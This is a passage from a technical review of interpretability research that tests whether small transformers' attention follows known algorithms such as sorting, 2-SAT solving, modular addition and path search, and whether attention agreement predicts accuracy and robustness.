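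The proof applies to this modified network and these prompts, so it doesn't show that the original attention followed the program. Before the replacement, the network still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right when the two heads selected for the task were ablated, so it could also produce most of the answers without them. Somani also reports that the prover found a counterexample on a short input outside the set of prompts.

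A failed proof can also be informative, because the prover returns an input that refutes the hypothesis. For another quotation-mark circuit, Somani found a program that matched it on all the sample data. The prover then found a three-character sequence, `!"!`, for which the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one.

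## When the network uses a different correct algorithm

A low agreement score is evidence against the network running one particular solver, on one schedule, with its reads at the positions the researcher expected. The network may still use a different correct algorithm. In the pointer-chain example, a perfect doubling network scored zero in its later layers against the one-step solver. After a low score, the researcher still has to find out whether the network uses another correct algorithm or relies on shortcuts.

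### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorting networks with two layers, one more than the task needs. Each network had one head per layer and no information about positions. The networks trained on lists of 16 numbers and differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers then switched off the attention in the second layer. Some networks kept sorting perfectly and the rest got almost every list wrong, with hardly any in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage. Switching off the first layer's attention made both kinds fail. On lists longer than 16, the two-stage networks still sorted almost perfectly, even when the list contained every number in the vocabulary, but the single-stage networks made more and more mistakes as the lists got longer.

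Two-stage and single-stage networks both roughly follow the rule "find the next larger number", but they do so in different layers. In two-stage networks, the second-layer head attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, and the first-layer head did so about 86% of the time. In single-stage networks, the first-layer head usually favoured the correct number but also spread its attention over several larger ones. On average, it gave more than 0.04 of its weight to each of about 3.6 positions, compared with about 1.5 for each head in the two-stage networks. The second-layer head in single-stage networks almost never attended to the number the network was about to write.

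If the reference pattern puts the read in layer 2, the two-stage networks would therefore have a top-1 hit rate close to 1 and the single-stage networks a rate close to 0, although both sort 16 numbers without mistakes.

In the two-stage networks, some of the first head's misses may be useful. Suppose the network has just written 250 and the next number is 262. If the first head attends to 270, the second head can use 270 as an upper limit and search only between 250 and 270. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first head to attend to a number they chose. The second head's largest weight then usually fell between 250 and the chosen number. It moved up as they raised that number, until it levelled off at about 300. The pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, so the upper limit probably helps mainly at medium distances.

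How the two layers divide the work also seems to depend on the gap to the next number. When the gap was 1, most two-stage networks could write the right number without the second layer's attention. At larger gaps, the first head shifted its attention to the separator and to numbers already written, none of which could be the answer. Redirecting the second head to another number at these gaps nearly always made the network write that number. Redirecting the first head, without changing what it passed to the second, had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

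This division helps explain the results on long lists. With 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 256, the average gap is about 15, but with 128 numbers it is about 2. Single-stage networks handle small gaps badly, and these gaps are rare in training but common in long lists. At eight times the training length, the first head in single-stage networks gave more than 0.04 of its weight to each of 8.7 positions on average, compared with 3.1 in the two-stage networks.

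Small training details determined which solution a network learned. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26% of networks were two-stage. Raising the size to 0.013 in the second layer increased that share to 100%, and raising it to 0.012 in the first layer instead reduced it to zero. Examining one trained network may therefore reveal little about another.

The claim in the study's title, that only one of the two algorithms works on longer lists, holds only for networks with one head per layer. With two heads per layer, every network was single-stage and sorted long lists correctly. Networks with a single layer and two heads also sorted them correctly. The failure on longer lists seems to come from relying on a single head, which a test that only counts stages would miss.

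The result reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same design to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. The single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow, while the single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. One possible reason is that *n* copies of the second-smallest number together attract *n* times as much attention as one copy. For the minimum to outweigh them, its score before the softmax must exceed theirs by more than log *n*, or about 2.3 for ten copies.

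On a third task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer again tended to do better on larger inputs. But the networks did not split into two clear groups, and the relationship was weaker than in sorting.

### A network that tries every assignment

Attention shows much of what the sorting networks do. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 2-SAT in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, and its attention showed only the first half of its procedure. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *z*", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. A textbook solver reads each clause as a pair of implications. For example, "*x* or *y*" means that if *x* is false, *y* must be true, and if *y* is false, *x* must be true. The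 solver follows chains of these implications and reports no solution if one chain leads from a variable to its opposite and another leads back.

The two-layer network receives ten clauses with up to five variables and got 99.76% of new problems right. In the first layer, the second variable of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the first variable, so the clause is gathered at one position. In the second layer, the heads attend mostly to these positions. Almost any solver needs the clauses, so this pattern is weak evidence of which solver the network uses. The second layer's attention also affects the answer in much the same way for every problem.

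The second layer's MLP computes the answer. Only 34 of its 512 neurons matter, and each responds when certain assignments of true and false satisfy the clauses. If any one of them is strongly active, the network classifies the problem as solvable. The network therefore checks all the assignments at once, which is possible because five variables have only 32, while 20 variables would have more than a million. A trace of the textbook solver's implication chains would match this network poorly, even though the network's method is sound for problems of this size.

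To check this account, Palumbo and colleagues wrote it as a short program and proposed four conditions, which they call axioms, that such a program should meet. They need a way to translate the network's activations into the program's symbols, such as a list of clauses, and a way to translate symbols back into activations. One condition, component equivalence, requires that

$$\Pr\big[\,a_i(t_i(x)) = h_i\big(a_{i-1}(t_{i-1}(x))\big)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

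where *t*ᵢ(*x*) is the network's state after stage *i* on input *x*, *a*ᵢ translates that state into symbols, *h*ᵢ is stage *i* of the program, and ε is the error rate. In words, if the program starts from the network's own previous state, its next state should match the network's.

The table gives upper limits on the error rates, in per cent, with 95% confidence. Palumbo and colleagues tried two accounts of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if at least one assignment from a certain set satisfies the clauses. The detailed one also covers assignments that make a neuron less active.

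| Condition | What must agree | Gathering clauses | Trying assignments, detailed | Trying assignments, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state and the one the program computes from the input | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 |
| Component equivalence | The network's state and the one the program computes from the network's previous state | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answers before and after the program replaces every stage so far | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
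| Component replaceability | The network's answers before and after the program replaces this stage alone | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The program identified the gathered clauses without error. The simple account of the neurons describes the network's state much less accurately than the detailed one, but replacing the network with the simple account changes fewer answers. A researcher who looked only at the answers would prefer the less accurate account. Palumbo and colleagues make a similar criticism of causal scrubbing, which does not compare internal states directly.

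The 18.2% error rate reflects a strict criterion, which counts a state as correct only if the program predicts all 34 neurons. The low replacement errors warrant more caution, because Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2 to get them, although they counted a neuron as active at 0.5 or above. Without this boost, replacing the stage changed up to 24.9% of answers under the detailed account and 13.5% under the simple one.

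They also applied the conditions to a published account of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The account's second stage matched the network perfectly when they counted states with the same effect on the answer as equal, but the error rate was 100% when they compared values rounded to one decimal place. So an account can pass or fail depending on how much detail it has to reproduce.

### Are Clock and Pizza different algorithms?

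The choice of detail also matters in a dispute over modular addition. The account that Palumbo and colleagues checked is the Clock procedure, which adds angles, while Pizza uses a midpoint. Zhong and colleagues derived the score that each procedure gives to a possible answer *c* for the inputs *a* and *b*:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

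where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on the distance between the inputs and is 0 when they lie opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues classified trained networks by measuring how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of inputs with the same difference, then dividing by its variation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the score depends only on the difference. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. They also trained networks with attention partly fixed to even weights. As they let the networks control more of their own attention, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks changed only when they had more control.

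Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They studied groups of neurons instead of single ones, looking at the inputs to the first MLP in hundreds of trained networks. Most of these neurons compute

$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi')$$

and in both kinds of network the two shifts φ and φ′ were nearly equal. They prove that when the shifts are equal, the whole group encodes only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint that Pizza uses. They found this in one of the Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that a true Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

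An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the shared method more abstractly. It compares the method used by both kinds of network to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, about four apart in one example, and several groups together narrow it to one.

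The reply casts doubt on whether the Clock networks multiply their inputs, as Zhong and colleagues proposed. The difference they measured in the final scores remains, so the networks may share a first stage and differ afterward. Attention can't distinguish the two procedures, because both read the same two numbers.

### Comparing several solvers

When the candidates do read different items, the researcher can score the network against each of them, but the candidates may make mostly the same reads on ordinary inputs. Suppose two solvers make the same read at 80 of 100 positions. A network that follows the second solver exactly scores 0.80 against the first, which looks like a good match. At the other 20 positions, it scores 0 against the first solver and 1 against the second. The researcher can find inputs with many such positions by running both solvers on random inputs and comparing their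 traces. For example, pointer chains of eight hops work well for distinguishing doubling from single steps, which is impossible with chains of one hop.

Candidate algorithms can also differ in how they respond to a change in the input. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used such differences to test four candidates in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences made of ten symbols. Each training sequence came from one of a limited set of Markov chains, which are tables of fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which.

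A solver can count single symbols or pairs of consecutive symbols, and it can either use the counts to weight the chains from training or predict from the counts alone. These two choices give four solvers. Shuffling the sequence keeps the symbol counts but changes the pair counts, so it should mainly affect solvers that count pairs. To detect use of the training chains, Park and colleagues gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

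All four solvers appeared, depending on the number of training chains and the length of training. With an intermediate number of chains, some networks began by relying on the training chains, moved to predicting from pair counts alone, and then slowly moved back. Park and colleagues described these transitions by treating each network as a mixture:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_{\text{network}} - \textstyle\sum_s w_s\, p_s\big)^2\Big], \qquad w_s \ge 0, \quad \sum_s w_s = 1$$

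Here *p*ₛ is the probability solver *s* gives the next symbol, and *w*ₛ is that solver's share of the mixture. If one solver gives a symbol a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.2 and the network gives it 0.5, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

The mixtures fitted the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues calculated the shares from sequences generated by training chains only, but the shares also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. This is good evidence that the four solvers capture something real about the networks. However, the method only compares predictions, so it can't show by itself that a network carries out the solvers' steps. There is also some evidence from inside the networks, since the researchers could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons when a network seemed to rely on those chains, but not when it seemed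 to predict from pair counts alone.

The same kind of fit could use attention tables, with a reference pattern for each solver. Each input would need its own score, because an average agreement of 0.5 with a solver could mean that the network follows it on only half of the inputs, or that it partly follows it on every input. Individual scores near 0 and 1 would suggest that the network switches between methods.

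### Testing what all the solvers share

Sometimes there are too many candidate algorithms to compare. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) faced this problem in *Physics of Language Models*, where they trained transformers on artificial grammars. In these grammars, each symbol expands into two or three others, level by level, until they form a string of hundreds of characters. Short stretches of a string are ambiguous, so the standard way to parse the whole string is dynamic programming, which combines stored answers to small questions, such as whether characters 1 to 5 form a phrase of type *b*.

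A program can work through these questions in any order and skip some of them, so the same algorithm has exponentially many versions. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tested only what all the versions need. If positions 1 to 5 form a phrase of type *b*, positions 6 to 9 form one of type *c*, and the grammar expands *a* into *b* and *c*, then positions 1 to 9 form a phrase of type *a*. A left-to-right network can identify a phrase only at its end, so it would store the first result near position 5 and the second near position 9. To combine them, position 9 has to read position 5. All the versions therefore need reads between the ends of neighbouring phrases.

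They first checked whether the network stores these results. Linear classifiers on the last layer of a network the size of GPT-2 small identified the symbols above each character in the hardest of their main grammars with 86% to 100% accuracy, depending on the level. In an untrained network, accuracy was between 45% and 71%. At the end of a phrase, the classifiers needed only the activations at that position or right next to it.

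They then tested the reads. The networks' attention depended strongly on distance, so they subtracted each head's average weight at the same distance:

$$B_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} - \bar{\alpha}_{i-j}$$

What remained was highest between positions that both end phrases. It was also higher for neighbouring phrases than for phrases further apart.

Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence for a method like dynamic programming, but one of their own comparisons weakens the case for the reads between phrase ends. They also trained a network whose attention was fixed to average evenly over earlier stretches of the string, regardless of the string's content. Classifiers recovered the symbols slightly better from this network than from the standard one, and it generated correct strings more reliably on the harder grammars. A network can therefore get this information without reading phrase ends selectively.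 The best networks did need attention that depends on content, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not block the reads between phrase ends to test whether these networks rely on them.

A shared pattern is also easier to match than a full trace. Other parsing methods may need to combine neighbouring phrases too, so a match supports a family of methods rather than one in particular. If the researcher has correctly guessed where the network stores its results, a poor match is evidence against the whole family, which makes it more informative than a poor match with a single solver.

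### When no known solver fits

The researcher can also start from the network and reconstruct its procedure. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, did this for path-finding. Their transformers had six layers with one head each. The input listed one-way connections between points in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The transformer had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

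The method changes one attention weight at a time, either to zero or to the largest weight in its row, and marks the weight as important if the score of the original answer drops enough. It starts with the last layer and then looks for earlier weights that affect the important later ones. Next, it changes parts of the input to find what information each important weight depends on. Linking the important weights gives a graph of the computation for one input, without assuming a particular solver.

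Saparov and colleagues raised attention weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a position attended strongly to every other position except the one its information came from. An agreement score would count this transfer of information as a complete miss.

They then compared the graphs with an algorithm they call path-merging. Each point stores a set of points it can reach. If point 1 stores {1, 2, 3} and point 3 stores {3, 4, 5}, point 1 can read point 3 and then store all five points. The sets can double in size with every layer, as in pointer doubling. The network does this for all points at once, so the trace of a search from the start alone would omit many of its reads. Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which also had six layers with one head each, solved a similar task on trees mainly by working back from the goal. A similar task and the same number of layers and heads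 are evidently not enough to predict which algorithm a network will use.

The researchers analysed 2,000 inputs and counted each as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every point on the path into the position that gives the answer. Path-merging explained almost all inputs in the networks that had learned the task well. The method did not find path-merging in an untrained network, so it does not find merges everywhere.

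Many of the merges were smaller than they could have been. In the example, point 1 might read point 2, which stores {2, 3, 4}, and gain only point 4. This would be an error under a strict doubling schedule, but it does no harm if later layers can make up for it. These smaller merges may explain why a network trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps of lookahead could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

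The analysis discards important reads that fit neither path-merging nor one kind of copying, so it shows that merges could produce the answer but does not rule out other computation. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. Reporting the share of important reads left unexplained would show how large a role these could play.

Some networks combine several procedures that are each unreliable. The midpoint method used in Pizza fails for opposite numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues' example network places the numbers around several circles in different orders, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle kept, and 91.4% with three. A researcher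 who compared this network with a single copy of the procedure would wrongly conclude that the network can't add reliably.

Other networks remain unexplained. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained four-layer sorting networks, some of which needed three or all four layers. They did not find the neat division of work they had seen in two-layer networks, and they left the mechanisms as an open question.

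For such networks, it helps to vary one kind of difficulty and see where accuracy falls. In the path-finding study, ordinary random graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead. A network trained on them did badly on problems that required looking five steps ahead, even though its training had included some. A network trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless was right almost every time. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests shortcuts but doesn't prove them, because the single-stage sorting networks also fail when the gaps between numbers become small, even though they follow a fairly orderly procedure.

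## Whether agreement predicts accuracy and robustness

A match between attention and a solver would be most useful if it helped predict when a network will be right. Predicting which of one network's answers are right requires agreement scores for many inputs. Predicting which answers survive an irrelevant change to the input requires pairs of inputs. Predicting which networks will work on longer or unfamiliar inputs requires many networks, each scored on ordinary inputs and then tested on harder ones. Success at one of these predictions is weak evidence for the others. For example, a network might follow the solver closely at the lengths it saw in training but not on longer inputs.

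### MechanisticProbe on a number task

Hou and colleagues tried to make the first two predictions with MechanisticProbe, the classifier method used to look for a solver's reads in a network's attention. Their 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA. Both models are now old, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for learning about current models.

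The method assumes that a correct solution forms a tree, with the statements needed at the start as leaves and later steps above them. One classifier uses attention to separate useful statements from useless ones. Given the useful statements, the other predicts each one's height in the tree, which gives the order of the steps. Hou and colleagues rescale each classifier's F1 so that 0 means no improvement over using an untrained network's attention and 1 means perfect. They call the results probing scores, with a useful-statement score for the first classifier and a reasoning-step score for the second.

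For example, when GPT-2 had learned to find the second smallest of 16 numbers, the first classifier had an F1 of 0.968, compared with 0.486 for the untrained network. The useful-statement score is therefore (0.968 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486), or 0.94.

In this task, the useful statements are the *k* smallest numbers, and the only later step is to pick the *k*-th smallest among them. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each *k* from 1 to 8, and each got more than 91% of new lists right. Their useful-statement scores were between 0.77 and 0.94, and reasoning-step scores were between 0.88 and 0.98. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored at most 0.26 and 0.21, respectively.

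The scores at different layers also suggest that the network first narrows the list to the *k* smallest numbers and then chooses one of them. When the classifiers received only the attention of the first few layers, the useful-statement score was already high, but the reasoning-step score did not become high until layer 10 of 12.

Hou and colleagues removed attention heads to test whether the network depends on this attention. They sorted the heads by how strongly their average attention concentrated on numbers of a particular rank, and separately on particular places in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40% most focused on place had little effect. When the task was to find the smallest number, the network still did well without the 90% of heads most focused on place.

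The experiment shows that GPT-2 needs heads whose attention depends on the size of the numbers. It does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the scores and accuracy are causally related, because almost any method of finding the fifth smallest number needs such heads, and the researchers did not select heads by how well they matched the tree. The reasoning-step score is also close to accuracy by construction in this task, because the number at the top of the tree is the answer.

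The two scores differ more on a harder version of the task. With lists of 64 numbers and *k* up to 32, accuracy fell gradually from nearly 100% to about 15%. The useful-statement score stayed above 0.3, while the reasoning-step score dropped to zero at around *k* = 20. The network evidently fails at choosing the final number before it fails at narrowing the list. An accuracy of 15% is still about ten times what guessing among 64 numbers would give, so a reasoning-step score of zero did not mean the network was guessing.

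### LLaMA's answers on ProofWriter

Hou and colleagues tested the predictions with LLaMA on the ProofWriter dataset. A typical problem contains the fact "Erin is cold", the rule "If someone is cold then they are rough" and up to 22 irrelevant statements, and the model has to judge whether Erin is rough. LLaMA received four worked examples in its prompt. For each statement, they averaged the attention its tokens received from each question token, took the largest of these averages, and then averaged over heads.

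The analysis leaves out problems that need more than one rule, which make up about 30% of the dataset. With two rules, a model can apply the first to the fact and then the second, or it can combine the rules first and apply the result to the fact. The annotated tree contains only one of these orders, so LLaMA could score low just because it used the other.

They then drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems and calculated accuracy and both scores for each sample. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the reasoning-step score and 0.27 with the useful-statement score. The two scores were not correlated with each other.

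The robustness test was to negate one irrelevant statement in each problem by wrapping it in "That … is false", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with a reasoning-step score below 0.7 and rose by around 4% in samples with a high score.

### What could produce these correlations

The 2,048 samples overlap heavily because they contain about 200,000 draws in total from a test set with only about 12,000 one-step problems. This does not by itself create a correlation, but it makes the result look far more precise than the data allow. All the samples also come from one network with one prompt format, so the correlation is evidence about which problems LLaMA gets right, not about which networks are reliable.

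Something that makes problems harder, most obviously the number of statements, could lower both the score and the accuracy. The table gives LLaMA's results on one-step problems with four worked examples and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model got every problem right.

| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | Useful-statement score, four examples | Reasoning-step score, four examples | Useful-statement score, fine-tuned | Reasoning-step score, fine-tuned |
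|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1% | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 90.5% | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 89.6% | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 88.4% | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 86.1% | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

The number of statements probably explains some of the correlation, since with four examples, accuracy and both scores are lower for 24 statements than for 4. But it is unlikely to explain all of it. Across the six rows, accuracy correlates more strongly with the useful-statement score (0.97) than with the reasoning-step score (0.77). If the number of statements were driving the results in the random samples, the useful-statement score should have been the better predictor there too, and the two scores should have risen and fallen together, but neither happened. Repeating the calculation among problems with the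 same number of statements would be the simplest way to check.

The reasoning-step score may also measure something simpler than the order of steps. If the one-step problems all start from a fact and then apply a rule, as the example about Erin does, a classifier can get the order right by telling facts from rules. Facts and rules are worded differently, so a language model might well attend to them differently without reasoning about either. An untrained network is a weak control for this because it has learned nothing about wording. LLaMA without worked examples would be a better control, since it answers at chance level (about 50%). If its reasoning-step score were also high, the score would have little to do with solving the problem.

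The useful-statement score predicts accuracy poorly. The fine-tuned model answered 100% of the questions correctly with useful-statement scores as low as 0.16. On ARC, a set of school science questions, LLaMA had a useful-statement score of 0.97 but answered only 56% correctly. It evidently distinguished the relevant statements but failed to use them well.

The fine-tuned model's low scores don't show that it ignored the useful statements. If 2 of 24 statements are useful, a classifier that labels every statement useless gets an F1 of about 0.48, averaged over the two classes. The untrained network's F1 was also 0.48. A nearest-neighbour classifier has difficulty with such a rare class, so the classifier, rather than LLaMA's attention, may cause part of the decline down the table.

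The robustness result is harder to explain away. Samples with high reasoning-step scores tended to have high accuracy before the change, so more of their answers could go from right to wrong, but their accuracy rose. Still, a rise in accuracy is an odd sign of robustness, because a network that ignored the irrelevant statement would give the same answers as before. If 8 wrong answers became right and 4 right ones became wrong in a sample of 100, accuracy would rise by 4 points although 12 answers had changed. Counting the changed answers would measure robustness more directly.

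The study gives moderate evidence that LLaMA's attention helps predict whether it will answer correctly, and weaker evidence that following the annotated steps makes the answer correct.

### A theorem about longer inputs

Predicting performance on longer inputs is a different problem, and for a very simple network there is a proof. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, study one attention head that chooses where to read by position alone. In general, they write the query-key score as a part that depends on the tokens plus a part that depends on their positions:

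$$a_{ij} = e(x_i)^\top W_c\, e(x_j) + \varphi(i)^\top W\, \varphi(j)$$

Here *e*(*x*ᵢ) is the vector for the token at position *i*, and φ(*i*) is the vector for the position. The rule that produces φ is called a positional encoding. The theory assumes that *e*(*x*ᵢ) does not affect which position gets the highest score.

A task specifies one correct position *t*(*i*) for every reading position *i*. For example, the task might be to read the previous token, or the token half the input's length back. Han and colleagues fit the matrix *W* so that the head reads correctly on inputs of length *L*₀. They then use the same *W* at a greater length *L* and calculate the simulation alignment, the share of new positions where the highest score falls on the correct position:

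$$\alpha_L = \frac{1}{|S_L|} \sum_{i \in S_L} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j \le i}\; \varphi(i)^\top W\, \varphi(j) = t(i)\Big]$$

*S*ₗ contains the reading positions beyond *L*₀ for which the task defines a target. The measure is the top-1 hit rate against a reference pattern at these positions, where the input is longer than before. Calculating it requires no trained transformer or test data because it does not depend on the tokens.

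By the theorem, a head that solves the task at length *L*₀ also solves it at length *L* if its simulation alignment at *L* is 1. At both lengths, the correct position must outscore every other by some positive margin. To see why the theorem holds, suppose *L*₀ is 20 and *L* is 60. Position 12 can read only positions up to 12, and their scores are the same at both lengths, so it still reads the correct one. The same holds for every position in the first 20. The later positions read correctly because the alignment is 1.

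The theorem's result depends mostly on its assumptions. A task counts as "solved" if the correct position gets the highest score, even if the output is wrong. With 60 visible positions, a score 0.1 above 59 equal competitors gives the correct position only 1.8% of the attention, so almost all of the head's output would come from other tokens. The theorem also covers only the fitted matrix, and a trained transformer may learn a different one. The theory doesn't cover sorting because a sorting head has to choose by content. Han and colleagues exclude addition for the same reason.

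A second theorem shows when perfect alignment is possible in the limit of long inputs. It applies to encodings in which the score depends only on the distance between two positions and is highest at exactly one distance. A head with such an encoding always ends up reading at that fixed distance. It can read the previous token at any input length, but it can't keep reading the token half the input back, because that distance is 10 for an input of 20 tokens and 30 for 60.

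Han and colleagues compared alignment with accuracy in small transformers, using five positional encodings and seven tasks. They trained the models on inputs of up to 20 tokens and tested them on inputs of 30 to 80. In networks with one layer and one head, 6 of the 35 combinations of encoding and task reached at least 50% accuracy on the longer inputs. All six had an alignment of 1, and the other 29 had alignments of at most 0.36. But a simple hand-written rule based on the type of encoding and task predicted the results about as well, so alignment is more useful for explaining the pattern than for improving on the rule's predictions.

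Alignment mispredicted accuracy in both directions. With one common encoding (RoPE), the head fitted to read the first token had an alignment of 0.80 at length 30, but the trained networks got only 13% right. With another (ALiBi), the alignment for reading the previous token was 0. Networks with one layer and one head failed, but those with two layers and four heads got everything right. The larger networks could use the tokens as well as the positions, or combine heads. In larger networks, high alignment remained a good sign, but low alignment was little reason to expect failure.

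### Accurate networks that don't follow the solver

The theorem assumes perfect agreement at the longer length. It doesn't show that networks that do well at longer lengths have high agreement, and the comparison by Saldyt and Kambhampati suggests that they often don't. Attention in their trained breadth-first and Bellman–Ford networks soon diverged from attention in the versions they had produced by a method they call neural compilation. Yet the breadth-first networks were highly accurate, and the Bellman–Ford networks averaged 86.6%, on graphs larger than the training graphs.

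Saldyt and Kambhampati measured a network's faithfulness to the algorithm by how well it predicted the algorithm's intermediate states and by how closely its attention matched that of the compiled network. Neither measure was strongly related to accuracy across the trained networks. Even networks that gave almost perfect final answers predicted the intermediate states well only for the first few steps.

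This is the most direct evidence against using agreement to choose between networks, but it has limits. Most of the breadth-first networks were close to perfect, which leaves little variation in accuracy to predict. The compiled network also represents only one version of the algorithm. It breaks ties by node number and makes every node with nothing to update attend to itself. A trained network could let such a node attend anywhere and ignore the result, which would lower its agreement without causing a mistake.

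The network's design may explain some of the gap between accuracy and faithfulness. When Saldyt and Kambhampati modified it so that heads could carry the lengths of connections, the average accuracy of the Bellman–Ford networks rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best networks did not improve. In tiny networks of about 500 parameters, design changes raised the average much more, from 39% to 74%. A small network apparently has to follow the algorithm more closely, while a large one can use another method, for instance by doing more of the computation in its output layers.

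The compiled networks started in perfect agreement with the algorithm, but further training on ordinary data lowered their average accuracy to 81% in one case and 82% in the other. Some runs stayed at or near 100%, depending on the order of the training examples. Ordinary training evidently does not keep a network following the exact algorithm.

A few other results do link attention to performance on longer inputs. In the sorting networks with a single attention head per layer, which layer read the next larger number predicted whether the network could sort long lists. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a different link, between two tasks that one network learns together. For example, a network trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits could often add longer ones if it also practised subtraction with up to 32 digits. Training it instead to copy the first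 number from longer inputs did not help, so seeing long inputs was not enough.

The benefit varied with the random starting weights and during training, so Cai and colleagues could look for signs of it inside the networks. They measured how much a network's attention tables differed between the two tasks. They also measured how much the tasks differed in which heads they needed, judging a head's importance by how much accuracy fell when they replaced its output with its average. In the arithmetic tasks, both differences tended to shrink as the network got better at the longer additions. In tasks such as copying and reversing strings, only the difference in needed heads tended to shrink.

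On the string tasks, success correlated with reliance on the same heads but not with similar attention tables, which is a reason to be cautious about agreement scores. However, these comparisons use successive snapshots of the same training runs, and two quantities that both change during training will often correlate even if neither affects the other.

### Predicting errors without a solver

A researcher who only wants to predict errors may not need a solver. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that a model is more trustworthy when its attention concentrates on one part of an image. They used three models that answer questions about images. Across 3,090 answers, correctness had almost no correlation with how widely attention spread (−0.012) or with the number of separate areas it covered (0.001).

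The next table compares predictors for one of the models, LLaVA, on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. It gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread of attention | 0.504 |
| Classifier trained on the attention of all 32 layers | 0.725 |
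| Linear classifier on the final hidden state | 0.620 |
| Classifier on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |
| How often ten sampled answers agree | 0.784 |

Attention contains some information about correctness, but a classifier can get much more from the best hidden state (a hidden state is the vector in the residual stream at one position and layer). This is plausible because the hidden state also includes the output of the MLP blocks, so it can reflect mistakes made after the model has read the right part of the image. In about 15% of the wrong answers that Mann and colleagues inspected, attention was sharply focused on the relevant object. Still, hiding the most-attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models relied on what they attended to.

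The gap between 0.725 and 0.956 probably overstates the difference between attention and hidden states. The attention classifier had to learn from 18,432 numbers per answer in a set of only 1,000 questions, and averaging the heads may have hidden useful ones. In PaliGemma, another of the three models, the best hidden state reached only 0.738. A more important limitation for comparison with a solver is that a head can attend sharply to the wrong object, and these experiments did not include a reference for where the models should attend.

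Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, predicted errors from attribution graphs, which connect a model's features by how much they contribute to each other. They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with versions whose features are easier to interpret, and built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They then trained a classifier to identify wrong steps from properties of these graphs, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. The table gives the classifier's AUROC for arithmetic, true-or-false logic and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

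| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Hidden-state classifier | Graph classifier trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 | 0.551–0.696 |
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 | 0.458–0.616 |
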